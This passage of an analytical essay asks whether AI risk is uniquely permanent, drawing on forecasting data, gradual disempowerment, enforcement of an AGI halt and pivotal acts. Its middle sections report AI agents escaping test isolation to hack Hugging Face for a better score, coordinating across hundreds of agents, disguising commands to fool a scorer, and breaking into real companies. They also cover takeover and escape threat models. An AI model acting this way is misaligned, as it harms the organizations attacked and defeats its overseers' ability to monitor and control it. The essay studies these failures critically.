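AGI might never arrive, or it might not seek power. Either possibility would lower *p*, the probability of a catastrophe, but neither would make a takeover easier to reverse if one happened. In Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, Scott Alexander notes that both the experts and the superforecasters in the tournament thought AGI was fairly likely by 2100. The superforecasters still put the chance of human extinction from AI at well under 1%, so their optimism must come mostly from how they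 expect AGI to behave.

### Losing control a little at a time

People could also lose control without a takeover. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, a 2025 paper, Jan Kulveit and colleagues observe that institutions serve people partly because they need them. Companies need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and culture needs human authors and audiences. If AI systems could fill all these roles more cheaply, institutions could prosper while neglecting people, and people would have less power to change this.

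Kulveit and colleagues expect these changes to reinforce one another. A company that replaces its workers may drive slower rivals out of business. As wages fall, a government comes to rely on taxes from AI companies, which gives those companies more influence over its laws. AI systems may also write much of what people read about whether these changes are good. No system has to plan a takeover or even disobey its owner, so RAND's four requirements do not apply.

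The oil states are a partial precedent. A government funded mostly by oil can neglect its citizens more than one that has to tax them, but it still needs people to pump the oil and guard its palaces. In Iran in 1978, oil workers went on strike against the Shah, and early the next year the army declared itself neutral, which ended his regime. If machines pumped the oil and guarded the palaces, the population would have no comparable leverage.

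There are good reasons to think people could reverse the process if they noticed it early. Sienicki and Sienicki stress that delegating decisions does not by itself disempower people, who may keep the legal right to decide, the option of replacing an AI system, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. A slow process would also give voters time to see what was happening, unlike a sudden attack.

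Whether a country could turn back from AI depends on how much it would lose by doing so. Its voters might decide to give up AI if that reduced national income by 2%, but they would have no realistic choice if it reduced income by 80% and left the country unable to defend itself, even if giving up AI were still legal. Countries might avoid this problem by agreeing to turn back together, but each would be tempted to keep its AI systems while the others gave theirs up. Turning back would also become harder every year if fewer people learned how to run hospitals, farms or armies.

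Nobody knows at what point losing control to a misaligned AI would become irreversible, or whether it ever would. Past institutions that seemed permanent, including slavery and absolute monarchy, ended in most places partly because the people subject to them could rebel or refuse to work. AI might take away people's power to do either.

Gradual disempowerment would meet the criterion if it became permanent, but it does not fit the proliferation argument well, because people could lose their influence gradually even if every AI system did exactly what its owner wanted, and stopping careless builders would not prevent that.

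### The chance of permanence that forecasts imply

The tournament's forecasts give a rough idea of how likely its participants thought different catastrophes were to end in extinction. The tournament defined a catastrophe as an event that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as a fall in population to below 5,000. Dividing the chance of extinction by the chance of catastrophe gives an implied *q*. The table combines figures from Hadshar, *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk* and *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, all for the period to 2100.

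| Group and cause | Catastrophe | Extinction | Implied *q* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters: AI | 2.13% | 0.38% | 18% |
| Superforecasters: nuclear war | 4% | 0.074% | 2% |
| Superforecasters: engineered pathogens | 0.8% | 0.01% | 1% |
| Experts: AI | 12% | 3% | 25% |
| Experts: nuclear war | 8% | 0.55% | 7% |
| Experts: engineered pathogens | 3% | 1% | 33% |

The superforecasters thought that nuclear weapons were almost twice as likely as AI to kill a tenth of humanity, but that AI was five times as likely as nuclear weapons to kill nearly everyone. Alexander suggests this may be because an AI could deliberately hunt down survivors.

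How much the expected losses from AI and nuclear war differ depends on whether future lives are counted. If every catastrophe short of extinction kills a billion people, the superforecasters' figures imply 48 million expected deaths from AI among people alive today and 45 million from nuclear war. If extinction would also prevent 10 trillion future lives, the expected loss from AI is about five times that from nuclear war.

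The experts' figures give less support to the idea that AGI is unique, since they imply that a catastrophe caused by engineered pathogens is more likely to end in extinction than one caused by AI. Only seven experts answered the questions about pathogens, so the 33% means little by itself. Both groups, however, thought an AI catastrophe was more likely to end in extinction than a nuclear one, roughly 4 times as likely according to the experts and 10 times according to the superforecasters.

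An implied *q* is crude because it divides one group median by another, and the median forecaster on extinction may not be the median forecaster on catastrophe. It also leaves out outcomes in which survivors never rebuild or live under permanent AI rule, so the real chance of permanence should be higher. Alexander gives three reasons why forecasters might have expected an AI to kill many people but not all. People might win a war against the AI, an AI might help terrorists without being capable of killing everyone itself, or an AI might defeat humanity but let people live. The last outcome would count as survival in the tournament, although people would have lost control of their future.

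Gradual disempowerment might not appear in the figures, because it could happen without killing a tenth of humanity. Someone who considers it the most likely danger could accept every number in the table and still think a permanent loss is more likely than a catastrophe.

The implied *q* for AI also grows with the period forecasters considered. For superforecasters, it is 1% by 2030, 4% by 2050 and 18% by 2100. They may have expected later systems to be more capable of finishing an attack, but that probably doesn't explain the whole increase, because their implied *q* for nuclear war also rises, from 0.2% to 2%.

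After the tournament, participants gave new estimates assuming that AGI would exist by 2070. The superforecasters who answered raised their estimate of extinction caused by AI by 2100 from 0.225% to 1%, and gave 3% for 2200. The experts raised theirs for 2100 from 2% to 6%, and gave only 7% for 2200. The superforecasters apparently thought that much of the danger would come long after AGI arrived, which is compatible with a slow loss of control but does not show that they had one in mind.

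Other forecasts of AI risk imply a higher *q*:

| Source | Disaster | Worst outcome | Implied *q* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey at the 2008 conference | 5% (a billion deaths) | 5% (extinction) | 100% |
| Metaculus, a forecasting website | 3.99% (over 10% of people die) | 1.9% (over 95% die) | 48% |
| The philosopher Joe Carlsmith | 14% (over $1 trillion in damage) | 5% (existential catastrophe) | 36% |

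Carlsmith's figure is striking because $1 trillion in damage is a far smaller disaster than the death of a tenth of humanity, and people would probably recover from most $1 trillion disasters. His *q* is high partly because he counts permanent disempowerment as well as extinction, and partly because he is considering AI systems that are already seeking power. He has since raised his overall estimate from 5% to more than 10%.

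In 2023, after the tournament, Katja Grace and colleagues ran a larger survey, asking 2,778 AI researchers about the risk of human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The median answer was 5%. It was 10% among researchers asked only about such outcomes caused by people's inability to control AI, even though that question is narrower. The survey covers more of the criterion than the tournament does, but it combines extinction with disempowerment and omits recoverable disasters, so it gives no value for *q*.

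Estimates of extinction risk can depend heavily on how the question is asked. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* points to an experiment in which members of the public gave extinction estimates about a million times lower when asked for odds rather than percentages. An employee of the institute replied that experts and superforecasters would probably be less affected, because the experts had already formed views and the superforecasters were used to probabilities, but nobody had tested this.

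There are reasons to distrust each group. According to a comment on the same page, about 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, so the experts may already have been unusually worried. The superforecasters earned their good record mainly on events within two years, and they had underestimated the growth of AI. They expected the most expensive training run by 2024 to cost $35 million, but a leak suggested that GPT-4, released by OpenAI in 2023, had already cost $63 million.

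Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side substantially changed the other's mind in four months of discussion, despite incentives to share their best arguments. When the organizers followed up with a few participants in May 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, most kept their estimates.

The tournament also asked participants to predict one another's forecasts, and those who did this best gave lower estimates of extinction. Among the top fifth, the implied *q* for AI was also lower, at about 5% for superforecasters and 8% for experts. However, skill at predicting other people's forecasts may have little to do with skill at predicting what an AI would do, and the expert figure comes from only five people.

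Even at 5%, the chance that an AI catastrophe would end in extinction is higher than the chance the superforecasters gave that a nuclear war would. But they expected people to survive 19 out of 20 AI catastrophes, and most others in the tournament also thought survival more likely than not. Treating every catastrophic loss of control as final is therefore a much stronger claim than these forecasters made, unless most of the survivors would live under an AI that never gave control back.

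## AI failures that were contained, and what they can teach

In July 2026, OpenAI lost and later regained control of some of its AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks over many steps, usually by running programs or browsing the web. The agents broke into another company's servers, but nobody died and the damage was limited. If most AI failures are like this one, people may get many chances to learn before one causes permanent harm. Researchers disagree about whether those lessons would still hold for an AI powerful enough to take over.

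### Degrees of lost control

The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Today's AI Threat* warns that comparing AI with nuclear war encourages all-or-nothing thinking. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organization Apollo Research, instead sort failures into three degrees. They measure severity, which is how many people a failure affects and how badly, and persistence, which is how hard the harm is to interrupt.

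| Degree | Harm | Economic damage | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deviation | Limited, and fairly easy to contain | Under about $1.4 billion | A coding agent deletes a company's database against instructions |
| Bounded loss of control | Great, and hard but possible to contain | From $1.4 billion up to an existential catastrophe | An AI locks people out of systems that hospitals and ports need, and recovery is slow |
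| Strict loss of control | Total and permanent | Existential catastrophe | Human extinction |

The $1.4 billion line is a threshold the US government used in 2011 for cyberattacks of national importance, adjusted for inflation. Stix and colleagues searched 130 publications and found 40 scenarios in which people lose control of an AI, but only 12 were specific enough for them to estimate the damage. The damage was bounded in eight of these, and the other four ended in extinction. The mildest would cost about $30 billion, far more than any real AI failure until then, so they concluded that no loss of control had yet happened.

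Severity and persistence look like the criterion's tests of size and recoverability, but persistence concerns whether a harm can be stopped, not whether it can be repaired. Stix and colleagues compare stopping a harm to interrupting a row of falling dominoes without standing the fallen ones back up. An agent that deletes the only copy of an archive does its damage in a second and then stops, yet nobody can restore the archive. Stix and colleagues also used the same dollar estimate for both measures, so their graph cannot show a harm that is small but permanent. They left out disempowerment as too uncertain, although it may be the most likely way to lose control permanently.

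Official definitions of "loss of control" over AI differ on whether it includes temporary losses. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI covers people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", which could be temporary. The 2025 International AI Safety Report requires "no clear path to regaining control". In September 2026, a United Nations scientific panel came closer to the European wording, describing a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*.

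The definition of loss of control matters to the argument that permanent harm separates AGI from earlier technologies. If a failure counts as loss of control only when people have no clear way to regain it, then loss of control is permanent almost by definition. Defenders of the argument would then have to show that such a failure is likely, and they could not cite milder incidents as examples.

### The attack on Hugging Face

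While OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could break into software, agents that should have been isolated reached the internet. They attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, to try to do better on the test. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, obtained limited private data and took credentials for its messaging system. They also gained control of one of OpenAI's research clusters. The company's customers were unaffected. In an earlier disclosure, OpenAI (2026) said that its models had also used accounts on four other services.

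Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI for the investigation described in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra (2026) writes that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be working separately exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack. She had expected a handful. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI asked the outside investigators to examine only the week from 7 to 13 July.

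Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first, stopped it on its own servers and announced it on 16 July. An alert at OpenAI set off an investigation three days later. Willison (2026) reports in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI learned its agents were responsible when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and found that Hugging Face had already cancelled them. OpenAI then stopped the tests and deactivated the model mainly responsible.

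OpenAI could have acted much sooner. In late May, nearly eight weeks before the alert, one of its teams saw an agent using the internet without permission. In early July, the agents caused an outage, and security staff repaired the damaged system without understanding what the agents had been doing. The agents were back online by 8 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several such signs and failed to act on others.

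Nothing in the published accounts suggests damage anywhere near $1.4 billion, so the attack was a deviation by Apollo's measure. But it doesn't fit the description "fairly easy to contain" well, because a first repair failed within days. The computer scientist Stuart Russell calls it a significant loss of control, which is reasonable under the European definition. It probably wasn't one under the International AI Safety Report's definition, because OpenAI could still switch the agents off once it knew what they were doing.

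### Other incidents, and the pauses

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, began checking its own tests two days after OpenAI admitted responsibility. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs. In six of them, Claude had broken into real organizations, three in total. In the worst case, Claude got into a database containing several hundred rows of real data. In another, it published malicious software that ran on 15 outside systems, and an automatic security check removed the software after about an hour. In the third, Claude broke into a company's web application but stopped without intervention once it identified the company as real.

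Anthropic halted all its cybersecurity tests on the day the review began, but the six runs had already finished, the earliest in April. The review therefore found the harm too late to stop it. Neither of the two organizations Anthropic managed to reach had noticed anything. By September, the company had disclosed a fourth incident, in which a model read someone's personal information after its attempts to abandon the task failed.

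Smaller incidents continued through the autumn:

- In September, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had exceeded their instructions on US government websites over the summer. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reports that they appeared to have gathered only public information, some of which they reposted elsewhere.
- On 20 October, about 40 agents run by a research company, Trajectory Labs, began probing the website of Epoch AI, an organization that studies AI progress. The Russian-language AndreyEx's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт* reports that Epoch noticed them, and that some returned to the real site after the researchers had moved the experiment to a copy.
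- On 18 November, OpenAI disclosed that an agent had written scripts for secretly copying someone's outgoing email to an unauthorized recipient. It never ran them.

All of these were deviations at most. There may be many more, since *Frontier AI 'Incidents' go from a Trickle to a Flood* (Parekh, 2026) cites a report that OpenAI and Anthropic were examining tens of thousands of episodes. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British research organization, counted 11.3 reported incidents a day in the month to 7 August, slightly above the previous peak of 10.5 in March. Some of that increase may come from people using more agents and watching them more closely.

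After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it meant to release. This stage of training rewards a model for completing tasks. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, reports a partial pause at Anthropic too. OpenAI paused again in late September, hours after disclosing the incidents on government websites. It said it would resume once it was confident in additional safeguards, and that it expected to have to pause again. The companies paused although nobody had been hurt, without waiting for the kind of major tragedy that Scott Aaronson had said might persuade him to support a pause.

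### The case for learning as we go

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor would expect people to keep responding in this way. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* compares AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world over decades. AI models may improve quickly, but organizations take much longer to adopt them, especially where mistakes could kill. An AI will have to do well at less important tasks before anyone lets it run something important, and a system that badly misunderstands its instructions should fail at those earlier tasks.

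Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that people can stay safe without giving an AI exactly the right goals. Operators can limit its permissions, monitor it and build in ways to shut it down. They regard even an AI that deceives its developers as an engineering problem that developers can work on before and after release. They want governments to focus on resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it. They also worry that confining AI to a few companies would make each company's failures more dangerous. If they are right, one careless builder would not be fatal, so the second premise of the proliferation argument would be false.

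The Hugging Face attack offers some good evidence that AI failures can be contained and learned from. Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion itself, with help from openly available AI models. OpenAI later found that its agents were over 100 times less likely to compromise computer systems when it tested them with the instructions and software it uses for ordinary ChatGPT customers. It also says that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in if it had been running during the tests that led to the attack.

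Bouke (2026), in *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents*, examined 22 incidents and found that in 20 of them the agent's surroundings had allowed it to exceed its limits. He divides the danger at each attempt into two factors:

**chance of escape = chance that the agent tries to exceed its limits × chance that its surroundings let it succeed**

Suppose both chances are 10%, so the agent has a 1% chance of escaping at each attempt. Its task is impossible, and it has a 4% chance of giving up at each attempt. If these chances stay constant and the agent can keep trying, it will eventually escape one time in five. Engineers could cut that to one in nine by making the surroundings half as likely to let it through or the agent twice as likely to give up.

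The second remedy seems promising. OpenAI's test contained 898 tasks. Its models had never solved 198 of them, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another. Bouke calculates that an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one. He also cites a separate experiment in which giving models a way to abandon impossible tasks reduced cheating from 54% to 9%.

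But the July attack also counts against part of *AI as Normal Technology*. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to grant AI systems power gradually, as the systems earn their trust. OpenAI's agents took access that nobody had granted them. Slow adoption by hospitals and power companies is less reassuring if an AI can get into their computers without permission.

### The "first critical try"

Eliezer Yudkowsky's "first critical try" is the first time people run an AI that would kill everyone if it were misaligned. In *AGI Ruin* (the version on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's website), he accepts that people can learn a great deal beforehand from weaker systems. He thinks people could solve alignment if they had a hundred years and unlimited retries. But he worries that the lessons from weaker systems may not be enough, and that people could not learn from a failure that killed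 them.

Some problems may not appear in a weak system. Developers cannot observe what an AI would do with a chance to overpower them while it is too weak to have one. Other problems may disappear after a fix and return in a more capable system. Developers could provoke future problems in a laboratory, but Yudkowsky thinks they would have to predict all the dangerous ones, reproduce them in the right form and find solutions that still worked on the stronger AI.

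Yudkowsky guesses that deceiving developers comes about midway in the order in which AI problems first appear. Deception has already begun. About 7% of the agents' transcripts that Cotra and her colleagues examined contained commands disguised as other commands, which the agents had apparently used to test ways of fooling an automatic scorer. If Yudkowsky's guess is right, developers have yet to see about half of the problems. But the early appearance of deception also gives them a chance to study it while they can still recover from mistakes.

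A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay expects alignment to be like ordinary engineering, such as building cars and skyscrapers. If each AI is only slightly more capable than the last, there may be no single attempt that has to succeed, and developers could adjust their methods at every step. Yudkowsky would reply that even if AI abilities grow smoothly, at some step an AI becomes able to overpower humanity.

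The disagreement also depends on how many safeguards have to work. Suppose ten lessons from weaker systems each have a 90% chance of holding for a much stronger one. If people need all ten to hold, their chance of success is about 35%. If they instead have three independent safeguards, each with a 10% chance of failing, and need only one to work, their chance of failure is 0.1%. Yudkowsky's picture is closer to the first case and Narayanan and Kapoor's to the second. But a strong AI might defeat all three safeguards for the same reason, and people can remove several at once. OpenAI, for example, ran its July tests without several of the protections it gives its customers.

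Defenders of the criterion need something like Yudkowsky's claim, because AI's record so far resembles that of other technologies, whose failures people survived and learned from.

### Whether the lessons carry over

Developers could test part of this. They could repair a problem in one model, apply the same repair to a much more capable one, and measure whether it still works. They could also publish a list of the failures they expect from their next model and later count the ones they missed. If repairs kept working across several large jumps in capability, with few unexpected failures, that would be good evidence for Narayanan and Kapoor's view. Repeated failures just after such jumps would support Yudkowsky's.

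Very little of this evidence exists. OpenAI's hundredfold improvement applies to its present models, and the company designed the measurement after the attack. The failed repair in early July fits Yudkowsky's warning that problems return, but it failed because the staff had not understood the cause, not because of a jump in capability. Engels and colleagues did find that oversight in their games became much less reliable as the capability gap between the two models grew, though those models were following instructions to misbehave.

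Anthropic's incidents give more reason for hope. The oldest of the three models continued its attack after recognizing that its target was real. The second, Mythos 5, suspected that it was on the real internet but convinced itself otherwise, and only the newest stopped. Anthropic warns that these were isolated incidents, not a controlled experiment. The pattern suggests that more capable models may behave better, but it cannot show that a particular fix carried over from one model to the next.

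The evidence on surprises slightly favours Yudkowsky. Cotra, who studies AI risk professionally, lists five things she had badly misjudged about the July attack, including the agents' willingness to sacrifice their own results for the group. Bouke examined 102 tests of agent safety, and none reported enough to estimate both factors in his formula as well as the chance of stopping. It is therefore hard to tell from published results whether a newer model is safer or merely faces stronger barriers.

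Even good data would not settle how an AI would behave once it could win. Claude attacked real companies largely because it believed they were part of a simulation, so its behaviour depended on what it thought its situation was. An AI might likewise behave well only as long as it thought that it was being watched or that it could not win. Nobody can safely test an AI that could win, and a test in which it merely believes it could is only as reliable as the deception. Yudkowsky's position, on the other hand, is hard to disprove, because he can dismiss any success with a weaker system by saying that the system was too weak to count.

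The record also contains only failures that somebody noticed. Cotra thinks the July agents could have hidden much better if they had been trying to fool people rather than a scorer, and that the attack may be the last clear warning. In late August, she predicted that within six months, by February 2027, the most advanced agents would probably be able to keep a secret operation running inside an AI company. People can also blame AI for failures it didn't cause. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* reports that the US homeland security secretary speculated that superintelligence had caused a series of computer outages in November. Investigators and the affected companies traced the outages to causes such as a router installation and a software bug.

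The same article quotes a September warning from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents could take over the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. That would be a bounded loss of control, at least hundreds of times worse than anything so far. If it happened and people regained control, Narayanan and Kapoor would have much stronger evidence for resilience, although Yudkowsky could still argue that the swarm was too weak to win.

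## An enforced halt to AGI, which could also be permanent

Even if defenders of the criterion are right that AGI is the only technology that threatens a permanent loss, they would still have to show that force makes such a loss less likely in order to justify using force. A war over AGI could do lasting harm, and so could a government powerful enough to stop every AGI project in the world.

### Yudkowsky's article in TIME

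Eliezer Yudkowsky applied the criterion most plainly in public in a March 2023 TIME article, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down*. He rejected a proposed six-month pause as far too short and called for an indefinite, worldwide halt to large training runs (the computations that produce the most powerful AI systems), with no exceptions for governments or militaries. Countries would track every GPU sold and cap the computing power anyone could use for training, then lower the cap as algorithms became more efficient.

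If a country outside the agreement built a GPU cluster, he thought members should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He also wanted nuclear-armed members to make clear that they would "run some risk of nuclear exchange" to prevent large training runs.

He gave his reason most clearly in a Twitter reply to someone who asked how many people could die to prevent AGI. He answered that enough people should survive to form a viable population with a sustainable food supply. As long as they did, he wrote, "there's still a chance of reaching the stars someday". He later deleted the reply because he worried that people would read it as support for a nuclear first strike.

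Vice's *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI* accused Yudkowsky of wanting to threaten countries with nuclear weapons. He denies this. He wants the strikes to be conventional, but accepts the risk that the other country retaliates with nuclear weapons. Vice's much stronger criticism is that neither China nor the United States would tolerate an airstrike on its own territory, so a strike on either would start a war that could kill billions.

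A commenter on the TIME article pointed out that Israel bombed an unfinished Iraqi reactor in 1981 and a suspected Syrian one in 2007 without starting a war. But neither country had nuclear weapons. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026), Yudkowsky considers a harder case, in which North Korea, with about 50 nuclear bombs, steals chips and builds an unmonitored data centre. He would have diplomats warn North Korea first, and would then destroy the data centre with conventional weapons. He doubts that North Korea would respond with a nuclear attack, but he would strike despite that risk.

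Yudkowsky regards such a strike as law enforcement, because a country would know the rule in advance and could avoid the strike by obeying it. He opposes attacks by individuals on AI companies. He thinks these attacks would be unlawful and also useless, because if one company closed, others would buy its chips and hire its researchers.

Critics in a LessWrong debate about the article replied that treaties normally bind only the countries that sign them. Attacking a country that never joined would be preventive war, much like the war Bertrand Russell was prepared to threaten in the 1940s. Yudkowsky concedes that such a strike would be extraordinary. Clear warnings might make a war less likely, but the alliance would still be threatening a preventive attack.

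### Weighing the halt against a nuclear war

The earlier model of expected loss can compare the two dangers. Enforcement lowers the chance of an AI catastrophe and raises the chance of a nuclear war, so it reduces the expected loss if:

**fall in the chance of AI catastrophe × loss from extinction > rise in the chance of nuclear war × loss from the war**

Suppose enforcement raises the chance of a large nuclear war by 5 percentage points. As before, the war kills 5 billion people and an AI catastrophe kills all 8 billion. The table shows how far enforcement would have to lower the chance of an AI catastrophe to break even.

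| Future lives at stake | *q* for nuclear war | Fall needed (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Any | 3.1 |
| 100 billion | 1% | 0.28 |
| 10 trillion | 10% | 0.5 |
| 10 trillion | 1% | 0.05 |
| 10 trillion | 0.1% | 0.0075 |

Yudkowsky told a reporter that AI had a 99.5% chance of killing him, according to *A.I.'s Prophet of Doom Wants to Shut It All Down*, a 2025 New York Times profile. If he is right and enforcement would halve the risk, the risk would fall by almost 50 percentage points, far more than any row of the table requires. At the AI researchers' median estimate of 5%, halving the risk would lower it by 2.5 points, which is enough if future lives count but not if only people alive today do.

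The superforecasters gave AI a 0.38% chance of causing extinction by 2100. Halving that risk would lower it by 0.19 percentage points. If *q* is 1% and at least 170 billion future lives are at stake, the model implies that someone who is more than 99% confident that AI will not cause extinction should still accept an extra 5% chance of a war that kills 5 billion people to get that reduction. Many people would take this as a reason to distrust the model. One commenter on the TIME article warned against adopting extreme plans just because a quick expected-value calculation favours them.

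Another commenter thought the proposal made sense if the chance of catastrophe was over 99%, and was "absolutely insane" if it was under 20%. In the model, halving a 20% risk would be worth an extra 5% chance of war even if no future lives counted. But the commenter also thought that bombing Chinese data centres would be suicidal. If enforcement raised the chance of war by 50 points, it would have to lower the AI risk by 31 points to be worthwhile, which is impossible when the risk is only 20%. With 10 trillion future lives at stake and a *q* of 1%, a reduction of half a point would again be enough. So people who agree about the danger of AI can still disagree about the airstrikes if they differ on how China would respond or whether future lives count.

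A halt has drawbacks even if nobody fights over it. Yudkowsky thinks that making superhuman AI safe could take 30 years or more. In another copy of the debate, a commenter estimated that between 1.9 and 3.8 billion people would die of ageing during a 30-year ban, and argued that some people would regard the ban as mass manslaughter if AGI could have prevented those deaths. If AGI were certain to prevent 1.9 billion deaths and only people alive today counted, the halt would have to lower the chance of extinction by about 24 percentage points to make up for them. If 10 trillion future lives were at stake, a reduction of 0.02 percentage points would be enough. A 53-year-old in the same debate said he was prepared to die waiting, though he would have favoured going "full speed ahead" if the risk were 1%.

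All these figures depend on the assumption that enforcement works. If a ban collapsed after ten years and the next builders were no more careful, the ban would only have delayed the catastrophe. A nuclear war could even raise the long-term risk from AI by destroying the institutions that study AI safety.

Governments could also strike by mistake. In 2003, the United States invaded Iraq partly because its intelligence agencies wrongly believed that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. If each of ten governments had an independent 5% chance of wrongly concluding that a data centre was about to produce a deadly AI, the chance that at least one would make the mistake would be about 40%.

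### Bostrom's vulnerable world

Nick Bostrom's 2019 paper on the vulnerable world hypothesis offers a case for exceptional measures that does not depend on permanent harm. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most of the balls so far have been white (beneficial technologies) or grey (technologies with mixed effects). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it.

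Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, people will eventually gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless they leave the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, governments cannot reliably prevent crimes by individuals and small groups, and the world cannot reliably solve problems that require global cooperation. People also have such varied motives that some would use a destructive technology even if doing so would badly harm them.

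Bostrom uses "devastation" to mean harm above the threshold mentioned earlier, such as the death of 15% of humanity, which survivors could recover from. He does not claim to have shown that the hypothesis is true, or that every measure that might help would be worth its drawbacks.

He considers four ways to stabilize a vulnerable world:

1. Restrict technological development.
2. Change people's motives, so that hardly anyone would want to cause destruction.
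3. Make preventive policing extremely effective.
4. Establish effective global governance.

Bostrom doubts that restricting technology or changing people's motives could work in general. Stopping all technological progress is unrealistic, he argues, although people could slow dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones. Changing motives would help little if even a few people were enough to cause a disaster. He therefore concentrates on policing and governance. To show what extreme policing might involve, he imagines everyone wearing a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones. Software would monitor the recordings and alert human officers to anything suspicious.

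AGI might require both policing and governance, since small groups could build it carelessly and states could race to build it first. Bostrom concedes that both measures are dangerous. Surveillance could strengthen a despotic government, and a world government would be a single point of failure. If a world government came under the control of a harmful ideology, it might never let anyone try an alternative.

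His remedies could therefore replace a recoverable danger with a permanent one. Suppose they prevent a 10% chance of a disaster that would kill 1.2 billion people and have a 1% chance of being permanent, but add a 1% chance of permanent tyranny. They save 120 million lives in expectation, but the 1% risk of permanent loss they add is ten times the 0.1% risk they remove. People who count only present lives might accept that trade, but people who rely on the criterion should probably refuse it.

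### Power that nobody could take back

A misaligned AI's rule might last forever because nobody would have the power to overthrow it. The rule of any group strong enough to stop every AGI project on Earth could last forever for the same reason. Such a group might keep the ban in place long after AGI had become safe, or use it as an excuse to suppress opponents. This is a more realistic version of Manson's objection that a precaution can itself cause a catastrophe.

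If only permanent loss matters, enforcement is worthwhile when:

**fall in the chance of AI catastrophe > (rise in the chance of nuclear war × *q*) + added chance of permanent tyranny**

The last two columns show the highest chance of permanent tyranny that someone could accept, again assuming that enforcement halves the risk from AI and raises the chance of nuclear war by 5 percentage points.

| Chance of AI catastrophe without enforcement | If *q* is 1% | If *q* is 10% |
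|---|---|---|
| 99.5% (Yudkowsky) | 49.7% | 49.25% |
| 5% (median AI researcher) | 2.45% | 2% |
| 0.38% (superforecasters) | 0.14% | None |

These limits are based on permanent tyranny destroying all of the future's value. If it destroyed only half, the limits would be twice as high. For most people who accept the criterion, then, permanent tyranny could be a bigger obstacle to enforcement than nuclear war, because there is a good chance that the world could recover from the war.

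The economist Bryan Caplan guessed in 2008 that there was a 5% chance of a totalitarian world government emerging in the next thousand years and lasting for at least another thousand. Its survival would depend on how easily people could overthrow it. With a 1% chance of falling each year, it would have a 37% chance of lasting a century and almost no chance of lasting a thousand years. If better surveillance cut the yearly chance to 0.01%, it would have a 90% chance of lasting a thousand years.

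Some people hope that a democratic country could hold this power safely. Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that the United States should stay well ahead in AI, use some of its lead to work on safety, and then oversee an international safety regime. He feared that a rival could use superintelligence to establish lasting totalitarian rule. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung share that fear in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, but warn that an American monopoly could also empower dictators inside the United States.

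A pivotal act is probably more dangerous in this respect than a treaty. The group that carries it out must have a more powerful AI than anyone else, and could use that AI to govern without needing soldiers or workers who might refuse orders. A ban with no exceptions would deny the enforcers such an AI. Yudkowsky's refusal to exempt governments and militaries is therefore an important safeguard against tyranny. But if one government kept an advanced AI in secret, the ban would leave it without competitors.

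The group might also be wrong that its own AI is aligned. If it is 90% sure, a pivotal act has a 10% chance of causing the catastrophe it is supposed to prevent. Yudkowsky wrote in "AGI Ruin" that he would accept a powerful AGI that could perform a pivotal task with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. That is a reasonable gamble for someone who thinks everyone will otherwise die, but a terrible one for someone who thinks the chance of that is 5%.

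Even without tyranny, a halt that never ended could be a permanent loss. Bostrom has long counted permanent stagnation as a type of existential catastrophe. A world without AGI might not stagnate, since people might still cure diseases and settle other planets. But anyone who thinks AGI could bring enormous benefits has to count losing them forever as a harm.

### Critch and Christiano on pivotal acts

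The AI researcher Andrew Critch argued in 2022 that planning a pivotal act does harm before anyone has AGI. If other developers learn that a company intends to shut them down by force, they have a reason to race or sabotage it. The company may also have trouble building a trustworthy team, because it has to recruit people willing to override everyone else's wishes.

Critch also argues that even if somebody must stop dangerous projects, it does not follow that the first company to build AGI must do it alone. The company could show governments what its system can do and leave them to regulate the hardware. In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, he suggests that many groups could make the world safe gradually, without any one of them performing a decisive act.

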